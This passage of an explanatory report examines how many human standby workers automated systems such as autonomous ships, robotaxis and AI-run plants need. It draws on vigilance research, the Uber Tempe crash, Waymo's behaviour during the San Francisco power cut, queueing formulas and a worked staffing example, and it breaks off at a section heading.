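The new code leaves crew numbers to the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. Under IMO's existing principles, the company proposes a crew that can do all the necessary work, and the flag state reviews the proposal and issues a document stating the minimum crew. The code requires one such document for the ship and another for the remote centre that operates it, even if the same centre operates several ships.

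When the flag state sets a ship's crew size, it has to consider normal operation, fallback states, emergencies and fatigue. It also decides which tasks must stay on board, and a company can't give remote operators a job they can't do safely from shore. This approach is sensible, but two governments can study the same ship and reach different numbers, as Germany and the United States did with the German ship design described earlier. Because owners can choose where to register a ship, a government that accepts smaller crews may attract more ships.

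The overall standard is the level of safety, security and environmental protection expected of a conventional ship. This resembles the equivalence test in aviation, but it is unclear how to apply the standard when a change improves one kind of safety and worsens another. In the earlier example, the unmanned ships saved four lives and lost $24 million more in property. The code doesn't settle whether a flag state may approve that trade-off, or whether it could if the extra loss were an oil spill.

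Seafarers' unions have tried to shape the rules. In Germany et al.'s *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), the ITF joined shipmasters' groups and four governments in proposing new text for the chapter on people. In a 2018 survey by the Nautilus Federation, a group of maritime unions, about 85% of the maritime professionals who replied considered unmanned ships a threat to safety at sea. Because their jobs are at stake, the survey is better evidence that they oppose unmanned ships than that the ships are unsafe.

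Shipowners have been cautious about how soon crews will disappear. A 2018 study for the International Chamber of Shipping, their main trade association, predicted no shortage of jobs for seafarers over the next two decades. Removing the crew would save owners the cost of wages and living quarters, but they would need more spare machinery because nobody would be aboard to repair an engine at sea.

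Technology firms want binding rules sooner. Their association, One Sea, asked for standard data collection and strict deadlines, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). Some delegations replied that the quality of the rules matters more than the target date.

Under the timetable in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), governments would adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030, and it would take effect on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this unrealistic and suggested 2036. IMO first wants an "experience-building phase" to learn from ships that use the voluntary code. The committee ran out of time to design this phase in May and put it on the agenda for its December 2026 session.

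That phase will probably produce little direct evidence about serious fires. Japan's current trials use four ships. If all four sailed continuously for four years, or 16 ship-years, the rate in the earlier example would give only about an 8% chance of even one serious fire or structural failure. A fleet of 200 ships would have about four on average over the same period, still too few to show how much worse such accidents are without a crew.

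Flag states could learn more from deliberate tests. The code already calls for simulations and full-scale trials before final approval. A company could set two identical controlled fires in a test compartment, one fought by a trained crew and the other by remote systems alone, and compare the damage.

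## Can someone who is usually idle act well when it counts?

A crew in a fire test knows that a fire is coming, so it may fight the fire better than a crew in mid-ocean that may have gone years without one. If waiting makes people worse at handling emergencies, better automation reduces a standby worker's value in two ways, because the worker faces fewer emergencies and is less likely to succeed in each. In the earlier example, better automation cut the worker's value from $100 to $20 an hour, assuming a 50% chance of rescue. If the longer waits also lowered that chance to 30%, the value would be $12 an hour.

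Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made the classic case for doubting that a usually idle operator will act well in an emergency. Designers automate a plant partly because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails. By then something is probably wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had learned by running plants by hand, and that later operators would never get that experience.

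The argument combines several different weaknesses, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

### Attention during a long watch

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a clock face in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch, and 26% to 28% in each later half-hour.

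Bainbridge concluded from this research that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens, so an alarm has to do the monitoring. The design rule is sensible, but the claim about people overstates the result, since Mackworth's volunteers still caught nearly three quarters of the signals at the end. Their signals came every two or three minutes, however. A standby worker may wait years for one, which is longer than any laboratory watch has run.

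Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of experiments and describe three ways people keeping watch come to miss signals. They may get worse at telling a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report one, or stop looking. The difference matters when designing the job, because a clearer display would help with the first problem and more tolerance of false alarms with the second, but neither would help someone who has stopped looking. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation covers every case.

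### Targets that almost never appear

People also miss more targets simply because the targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a simulated baggage search that Wolfe and colleagues used to show this in 2005. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% of the images did.

In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied much rarer targets, using millions of searches from an airport security game. Of the game's 78 illegal items, 30 each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted 27% of these, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

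Players lose little by missing a bomb in a game, so the figures may exaggerate the problem for professionals. But trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The effect is most relevant to standby workers who have to spot subtle signs of trouble, such as a remote operator checking camera images. It is weak evidence about whether an engineer would respond to a fire bell.

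### Losing track of the situation

Once people notice a problem, they still have to work out what is going on. Bainbridge reported that operators who ran plants by hand often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over doesn't have that time. The automation may also have hidden the fault by correcting for it until it no longer could.

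In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people clips of motorway traffic lasting from 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judge their speeds. People placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their speed judgments were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who takes the wheel after three seconds therefore does so without fully knowing what is around the car.

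### Surprise

Airline pilots practise emergencies regularly, but they usually know which one is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies from their standard training, presenting each once in the familiar way and once unexpectedly (*The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, 2013). The pilots responded correctly and much alike to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied a lot from pilot to pilot.

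The pilots had just shown that they had the skills. They had trouble recognising the situation and choosing a response. Routine training gives them little practice at either, because they know from the timetable which situation is coming and how to respond.

### Skills that fade

Bainbridge expected both manual skill and knowledge of the process to fade without use. For pilots, the prediction about knowledge has held up better. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.

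The most discussed recent evidence about AI comes from doctors who examine the bowel for growths that could become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The centres used the AI on some days but not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. In these examinations, doctors found at least one precancerous growth or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

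The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the study wasn't randomized, and something else may have changed between the two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), AI researcher Venet Osmani advised caution about blaming AI alone. The doctors also found about as many advanced growths per examination as before, so the growths they missed may have been mostly less dangerous. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

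A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill from using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that chance could easily explain. The less experienced doctors found more while using AI, but afterwards they did no better or worse than before, once the researchers had allowed for differences between patients.

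Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. The effect appeared within three months in Polish doctors who averaged almost 28 years' experience, which looks more like a change in how carefully they searched than a loss of knowledge. A standby worker is closer to the Polish doctors' position, because the automation does the work until it fails. But all of these doctors did every examination themselves, so neither study tests a person who mostly waits.

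### A backup who was not looking

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives an unusually exact account of what the backup driver was doing.

The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her or predicted her path. Uber had designed it to leave emergency braking to the operator in the driver's seat once a collision was unavoidable. The operator had a clear view of the pedestrian for all 5.6 seconds, but was looking down towards a phone streaming a television show. The operator looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Over the whole drive, the operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving.

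About 19 minutes before the crash, the system gave an alert that it was disengaging, and the same operator took control three seconds later. The operator missed the later emergency, which came without an alert. The laboratory work would predict this difference, but one person on one drive can't establish a general rule.

The operator broke a clear rule against using a phone, but Uber had made the rule easy to break. It checked the videos from inside its cars infrequently, usually after somebody had reported a problem. In autumn 2017 it had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The second person's job had been to log events on a laptop, so they might not have seen the pedestrian in time, but having a colleague in the next seat would probably have deterred the operator from watching television.

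Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking turned on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse. Still, Uber was relying on a person in an emergency that the factory braking would probably have handled.

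### Firefighters wait too

Firefighters and on-call doctors spend long periods waiting and are still very useful when called, but their jobs differ from the Uber operator's in several ways.

| | Firefighter | On-call surgeon | Uber test-car operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices the emergency | A caller or a fire alarm | Hospital staff | The operator |
| Time to respond | Minutes | Minutes to hours | Seconds |
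| Practice | Callouts and drills | Regular operations | Occasional takeovers |
| While waiting | Can rest, train or do other work | Can sleep or do other work | Has to watch the road |

The firefighter doesn't need to stay vigilant, has time on the way to find out what is happening, and uses the same skills often. The job is harder without these conditions. A firefighter at a rural station with few callouts will lack practice, and a doctor who has just woken may be groggy, as the resting pilots were in the cockpit trials.

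Calling the worker by alarm replaces one problem with another, because the alarm has to work. For a worker who relies on one,

**rescue probability = chance the alarm sounds in time × chance the worker then succeeds**

Suppose a worker successfully handles 80% of emergencies when an alarm alerts them. If the alarm catches 90% of emergencies, the worker will handle 72% of them. But an alarm that uses the automation's sensors may fail along with it. If the alarm catches only half of the emergencies that the automation fails to handle, the worker will handle 40% of those. Uber's software could not have warned the operator in good time about a collision it had not predicted.

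The worker also needs enough time. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control at 70 miles an hour when nothing was wrong. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and a car at that speed travels about half a mile in 25.7 seconds. People would presumably hurry in an emergency, but a designer who plans for the average driver will leave the slowest ones without enough time.

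Some emergencies happen too fast for any person to respond. In Volvo's simulation, the car's collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, but the operator had taken three seconds to respond to the earlier alert. Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system.

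### Measuring the rescue probability

The rescue probability is the easiest part of the value formula to measure, because a company can stage emergencies instead of waiting for them. Airports already do something similar with threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and tells screeners who spot it that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard have to retrain (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*).

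A company could test remote operators in the same way, by feeding a simulated emergency to their screens during an ordinary shift. It should choose the times at random, including the last hour of a night shift, and tell nobody on duty. Before the test, it should define success as preventing the loss, not merely noticing the problem. Emergencies that the operator never notices count as failures.

Suppose workers succeed in 45 of 60 drills. The estimate is 45/60, or 75%. A standard way to find the 95% interval is the Wilson formula, where p is the observed share, n is the number of drills and z is 1.96:

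**[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)**

This gives a range of about 63% to 84%. In the example with the older automation, the emergencies left to the worker would cost $200 an hour if nobody handled them, so the post is worth $150 an hour, with a range of roughly $126 to $168. If the worker also costs $150 an hour, 60 drills are too few to tell whether the post pays for itself. Narrowing the range to about five percentage points either side would take nearly 290 drills.

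The formula assumes that the drills are independent, but they aren't if six workers did ten drills each and some workers are much better than others. With a correlation of 0.2 between one worker's results, the 60 drills give only about as much information as 21 independent drills, and the range widens to 54% to 89%. Testing many workers once or twice each is better than testing a few repeatedly.

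Even so, an uncertainty of ten or twenty points is small for this subject, where companies often don't know the rate of unhandled emergencies to within a factor of ten.

### Why drill scores may be too high

Frequent tests change the performance they are meant to measure. Becker and colleagues asked students to search images for letters that were rarely present. In some sessions, they added test images that always contained a target, followed by feedback. In one experiment, the students found 68.0% of the real targets without the tests and 75.6% with them. If a company runs many drills for a month and then stops, its workers may therefore get worse again.

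The benefit also depended on which targets the tests contained. In another experiment, students searched for two letters, but some students' test images all showed the same letter. Those students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Similarly, practising for a power failure could easily leave workers no better at handling a cyberattack.

This is a serious limitation because the emergencies left to people will include many that nobody foresaw. Bainbridge pointed out that trainers can't simulate an unknown fault. Suppose workers succeed in 75% of familiar emergencies but only 40% of novel ones, and half of the real emergencies are novel. They would then succeed in 57.5% of real emergencies, and the post would be worth $115 an hour instead of $150.

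A company can reduce this bias by having outsiders write new scenarios and keep them secret from trainers. It should separately report workers' results from their first attempt at each scenario, since later attempts also measure memory. These drills would still cover only situations the outsiders could think of.

### What helps

Rotation is the best-supported remedy for jobs that require watching. Klein and Feltmate report that a half-hour break or even a phone call could reduce or eliminate the decline in performance in Mackworth's experiments, while urging people to pay more attention had no effect. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and required a break after two hours. The old policy had allowed four and a half hours without a break, but two hours is still much longer than the half hour it took Mackworth's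 volunteers to get noticeably worse.

Uber also installed a camera that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds. This would probably have caught the Tempe operator, whose longest glance down lasted 26.5 seconds. The camera can't detect whether someone looking at the road is thinking about it.

Many attempts to help people find rare targets have failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including showing people which parts of an image they hadn't yet looked at and making them wait before answering. In an earlier series of seven attempts, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also led to more false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no such increase when they inserted test images, but about one image in six was a test, which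 would mean many interruptions in a busy airport. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted tests did no better than having a second person read the images.

Practice should focus on the skills people lose, which for the pilots in Casner's studies were recognising unexpected problems and keeping track of the aircraft, more than hand-flying. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or using a simulator where manual control would be absurd. Making the real automation fail on purpose is riskier, because workers may stop trusting it.

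Whether other work helps bored people stay ready to step in depends on the kind of work. Bainbridge noted that operators can write down instrument readings without taking in the numbers. In the driving simulator, people took longer to resume control when they had been busy with an unrelated task. Work that requires understanding the current state of the system, such as planning the next stage of a voyage, seems more promising, though there is little direct evidence that it improves rescues. Someone who waits for an alarm and has several minutes to respond can do almost anything in the meantime.

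Better alarms help if they leave the worker less to figure out. Bainbridge warned that a mass of flashing lights confuses people, and wanted automation to fail obviously so that people would notice a fault before it was too late. Giving the alarm its own sensor would also make it less likely that one fault disables both the alarm and the automation.

All of this costs money, and Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automation may require the most spending on training, because operators get so little practice on the job. Under the value formula, that spending becomes harder to justify as automation improves. If training raises the rescue probability from 50% to 75%, it adds $50 an hour to the value of the post with the older automation. With the better automation, which leaves a fifth as many emergencies, it adds only $10, although the workers probably need the training more.

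## Can one person stand by for many machines?

Better training is easier to afford when one worker covers many machines. In the last example, training added only $10 an hour to the value of a post that covered one machine with good automation. If the worker could cover 40 such machines equally well, training would add $400 an hour. The worker's wage is also spread across the machines. A backup driver who earns $30 an hour costs $30 for each hour a car is on the road, while a remote operator on the same wage who covers 43 cars, Waymo's approximate ratio in early 2026, costs about 70 cents per car each hour. But these savings depend on the cars needing help rarely and at different times.

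### Ten people for a thousand cars

Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless cars, and each asks for help once every 10 hours, for three minutes. That makes 100 requests an hour, or 300 minutes of work, which keeps five people busy on average. A team of exactly five would fall further behind over time, because requests arrive unevenly and the minutes staff spend idle in quiet spells can't be used in busy ones.

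Ten people cope easily. If requests arrive independently and vary randomly in length, the Erlang C formula gives the chance that a request finds everybody busy. With c people and an average of a busy at once, it is

**P(wait) = W / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + W), where W = (a^c / c!) × c/(c − a)**

With c = 10 and a = 5, this comes to 3.6%. The same ten people would do much worse if each looked after a separate group of 100 cars.

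| Arrangement | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ten groups of 100 cars, one person each | 50% | 3 minutes |
| One group of 1,000 cars, ten people | 3.6% | 1.3 seconds |

Pooling works because one group is usually quiet when another is busy. The advantage grows with fleet size, so a fleet of 10,000 cars would need about 64 people, rather than 100, to ensure that fewer than 4% of requests have to wait.

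Now suppose a power cut leaves 300 cars needing help within a few minutes. That is 900 minutes of work, so the ten people need 90 minutes to clear it, and the average car waits about 45. If ordinary requests kept arriving as usual, they would take half the team's time and the backlog would last about three hours. Clearing the 300 requests in ten minutes would take 90 people.

This problem barely shows in the yearly average. The fleet makes about 876,000 ordinary requests a year, and the power cut adds 0.03% to that, so a manager who planned from the average would see no reason to hire anyone.

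*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) studies a remote centre for driverless cars in which a single car losing autonomy creates several tasks at once. It finds that the size of these batches affects performance more than how often they arrive. A city-wide fault creates a far bigger batch, which can keep growing because a car that waits at a junction blocks other cars, and those may then need help too.

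### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car asks remote staff to confirm that it should go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog and slowed the replies.

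Two filings with California's utilities regulator give the details. One is the company's own, Waymo (2026). The other is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also represents the views of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo's cars begin to meet dark signals |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is in the way |
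| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own buildings are losing power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | Reports of trouble with driverless cars reach their peak |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including stops in ordinary traffic jams. Some cars must have stopped more than once, so there were fewer stalled robotaxis (driverless taxis) than the over 1,500 reported by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to fetch the others, at least 63 of them.

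Waymo's hotline for police and firefighters failed at the same time. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo said at a city hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed its response to hotline calls.

The confirmation checks were a precaution left over from Waymo's early deployment, when the fleet was smaller. Many of the cars could probably have crossed safely without confirmation, in which case waiting for a person did more harm than good. Some checks may have prevented a crash, but Waymo hasn't published how many changed what a car did. Crash records would also leave out the late ambulance, because there was no collision.

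Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo kept carrying passengers for almost an hour after the requests surged, which supports his view.

We don't know how many remote staff were working that evening, but Waymo later said the number is typically about 70 worldwide. If all 829 cars had requested help at once and all 70 people had been free, each person would have had about 12 requests to answer, which would take six minutes at 30 seconds per request. But a car might need help again at the next dark junction, and the staff also covered other cities.

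Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. At the hearing in March 2026, Waymo described a new system for deciding which problems to handle first, but it would not say how many operators it had for its fleet or when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

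### More mass stoppages

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu began stopping on the roads of Wuhan, according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 had stopped (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). There were minor collisions, but police reported no injuries.

This shared failure differed from the one in San Francisco, where the cars worked but waited for people. A suspected fault in Baidu's own system stopped the cars in Wuhan, and the passengers then needed people to help them. One passenger read on a screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came (The Republic). Another spent nearly two hours in a car on a ring road with trucks speeding past on both sides. He says in City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*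 that his calls for help from the car kept cutting off.

Heavy traffic after fireworks on 4 July 2026 left dozens of Waymo cars stuck in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and had to be towed. People nearby reported losing mobile phone service. In ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), Koopman said that Waymo had only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once.

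Waymo paused its San Francisco service again on 18 November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and held up traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This time the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. That may have kept the disruption smaller than during the December power cut, but the two events are too different for the comparison to prove it.

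### Giving advice or driving the car

How many cars one person can cover depends on what the person does. California's rules distinguish a remote assistant, who gives a car information or a new goal, from a remote driver, who steers or brakes it in real time (California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*). An assistant can answer a question and move on to another car within seconds, while a remote driver can drive only one car at a time.

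Most US driverless-vehicle companies say their remote staff only advise. Aurora (2026), a driverless truck company, told Senator Markey that its staff cannot drive a truck remotely, and that a truck that gets no answer pulls over safely by itself. Tesla lets its operators drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 it had used this only in training.

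Connection delay matters more when a remote operator drives the car than when they only advise it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car at 60 miles an hour travels 26 feet, while one at Tesla's speed limit travels about four. The companies' average delays ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds.

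Advice can be dangerous too. The Senate report describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote assistant gave the car wrong information, although the companies say their cars reject unsafe suggestions. A remote assistant with a long queue would presumably make more mistakes like this.

Waymo keeps its exact ratios confidential. The rough figure of 43 cars per operator overstates how many cars each person covers at any moment, because not every car is on the road. But the figure understates how many cars there are for each person who can handle a serious incident, because only a specialist team in the United States deals with crashes, police and towing. The ratio may also have changed, since Waymo was deploying cars in 15 US cities by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

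### What regulators require

The Senate report found no federal standards for remote operators' qualifications, response times or location. About half of Waymo's remote operators are in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. The median one-way delay is 250 milliseconds from there and 150 from Waymo's US centres. This difference hardly matters if the operator is answering a question. Unfamiliarity with American road rules seems a more serious worry, though Waymo says it trains its overseas staff in them.

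California adopted stricter rules in April 2026. Remote drivers need a permit, while remote assistants need only a valid driving licence (Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Companies must describe their response times and their average and maximum delays in the safety case they submit to the state.

The rules also address what went wrong in the power cut. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and must direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official request (Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*). Thirty seconds is a great improvement on 53 minutes, but a company could meet the first requirement by hiring more people to answer calls, which would not by itself get the car out of the way.

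### Several aircraft or ships at once

Experiments with aircraft and missiles suggest that people reach their limit well before they are busy all the time. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007), 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Their performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse with 16. Cummings and Guerlain compared this result with the performance of air traffic controllers, who do worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11, and suggested that performance drops once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time.

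The earlier queueing calculation gave 64 people for 10,000 cars, but they would be busy 78% of the time. Keeping them busy less than 70% of the time takes 72 people. In a large pool, human workload can therefore limit the savings before the queue does.

The missile operators were busy throughout, whereas a ship's remote operator might wait weeks for a problem that takes hours to resolve. The new code for autonomous ships lets one centre operate several of them. Suppose one person covers six ships, and each needs that person's full attention for five hours once every 1,000 hours. While the operator deals with one ship, there is about a 2.5% chance that another will need help. The six ships would have about 53 such incidents a year, so two would overlap slightly more than once a year. A backup shared by several operators could cover most of these overlaps, unless one storm caused trouble for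 the whole fleet.

Standing by for many machines looks more workable with single-pilot airliners, if the only emergency is a pilot's incapacitation. At the US rate, a ground pilot standing by for 100 of these aircraft would have to respond about once in five years of continuous operation, and almost never to two cases at once. But a satellite navigation failure or a closed airport could lead dozens of lone pilots to ask for help at the same time, and their aircraft couldn't stop while they waited.

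### When the connection fails

A remote worker's rescue probability depends on more than skill:

**rescue probability = chance the connection works × chance someone is free in time × chance that person succeeds**

Here is an example with invented numbers. On an ordinary day, the connection works 99.9% of the time, someone is free for 96% of requests, and that person succeeds in 80% of cases, so the probability of a rescue is 77%. In a city-wide emergency, the connection works half the time and someone is free for 10% of requests. With the same 80% success rate, the probability falls to 4%. If half of all unhandled emergencies happen during city-wide emergencies, the average probability of a rescue is about 40%. A company that ran its drills only on ordinary days would estimate 77%, nearly twice the actual average.

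Power cuts can disrupt the connection to the cars as well as the traffic lights. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the December power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo can move work between its four remote centres if one fails, but that doesn't help if the phone masts around the cars have no power.

A second mobile network helps less than it appears to, because the same event can disable both networks. If each network is down 0.1% of the time and they fail independently, they are down together for about 32 seconds a year. If 5% of one network's downtime comes from causes that also disable the other, that rises to about 26 minutes a year. Those minutes are likely to come during a storm or a power cut, when the cars most need help.

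Some tasks need a person on the spot even with a perfect connection. A remote operator cannot tow a car with a flat battery, free a passenger from a jammed door or treat an injury. On a ship, such tasks include fighting a fire and repairing an engine.

Pooling standby staff works less well when they have to travel to the machines. If ten roadside crews each needed 45 minutes per car, including the drive, collecting the 63 cars in San Francisco would have taken nearly five hours. The crews would also have had to drive through the same traffic jam.

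### What helps when every car calls at once

A company can keep reserve staff on call. In the example with 300 requests, if 30 extra people log on after 20 minutes, the backlog clears in about 38 minutes instead of 90, but 38 minutes is still too long for an ambulance to wait. The reserves cost little if they normally do other work for the company, but they will be out of practice. They should live in different cities so that one power cut can't stop them all from logging on.

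Answering many cars at once is far more efficient than answering each one separately. If 300 cars all ask about dark traffic lights, one person can answer all of them by marking the area as blacked out. Waymo's new system works roughly this way. But a wrong answer would then affect 300 cars instead of one, and somebody has to recognise that the requests share a cause. The method is also less useful if each car is stuck for a different reason. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, published a commentary pointing out that robotaxis blocked one another in December, so some had to move before others could. Operators who deal with each car separately may not see which ones need to move first.

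The company can also put fewer cars on the road. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says it reduces the number of available cars when its remote staff are too busy. California's regulator can now limit a company's fleet size when public safety requires it (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Reducing the fleet works well for a forecast storm but is less useful once the trouble has started, because the cars already out still have to get off the road. In December, reports of trouble peaked after Waymo had suspended its service.

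If cars could stop safely without human help, the person standing by would be under much less time pressure. California defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't continue. A car that stops in a traffic lane could meet that definition and still block an ambulance, and a passenger stopped on a ring road among speeding trucks is still in danger. Pulling in to the kerb is much better, but there may not be enough spaces if a hundred cars need to stop at once. The best place to stop also depends on the emergency, since a spot that is out of the way in a power cut could be on an evacuation route in a fire.

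Local emergency services are often nearest to a stuck car, and Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its vehicles. But these services are busiest during a city-wide fault. On the day of the power cut, San Francisco's emergency operators received about 40% more calls than usual, and the fire department about 58% more. City officials and Waymo agree that the company relied too much on emergency services.

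San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. An exercise could measure how long it takes to clear a street of stalled cars when the phone network is down and fire crews are elsewhere. It would have to include roadside crews as well as remote staff, because a company that tested only its control room could pass without moving any cars.

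## How many standby workers should an AI deployment keep?

An exercise like that measures how well standby workers would cope. To decide how many to employ, the company has to list the emergencies, estimate how often the automation will fail to handle one, measure the rescue probability, put a price on the loss, and subtract the harm the workers do. It can then compare the result with other ways of spending the money.

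In this invented example, a company uses AI to run ten small chemical plants, each with one standby worker on site day and night. Each post costs $70 an hour, or about $613,000 a year. Together, the plants have run for 200,000 hours without an unhandled emergency. Workers succeed in 75% of surprise drills. An unhandled emergency would cost $15 million on average.

### Listing the emergencies

Engineers can start the list of emergencies from their own hazard studies, then add near misses, accidents at similar plants and whatever the workers remember dealing with. For each one, they should note who would notice it, how many minutes there are to respond, whether the response needs hands on site, and whether one cause could hit several plants at once. One worker covering ten plants from a control room might deal with a leaking valve as well as ten on-site workers would, but not with a power cut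 at all ten plants at once.

Each emergency on the list should have its own rate, rescue probability and loss where the data allow it. Suppose half of the emergencies cost $5 million each if workers fail, and workers succeed in 95% of them, while the other half cost $25 million each and workers succeed in 55%. The averages are still 75% and $15 million, and multiplying them gives $11.25 million, but workers prevent an average loss of only $9.25 million per emergency.

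### What 200,000 clean hours can settle

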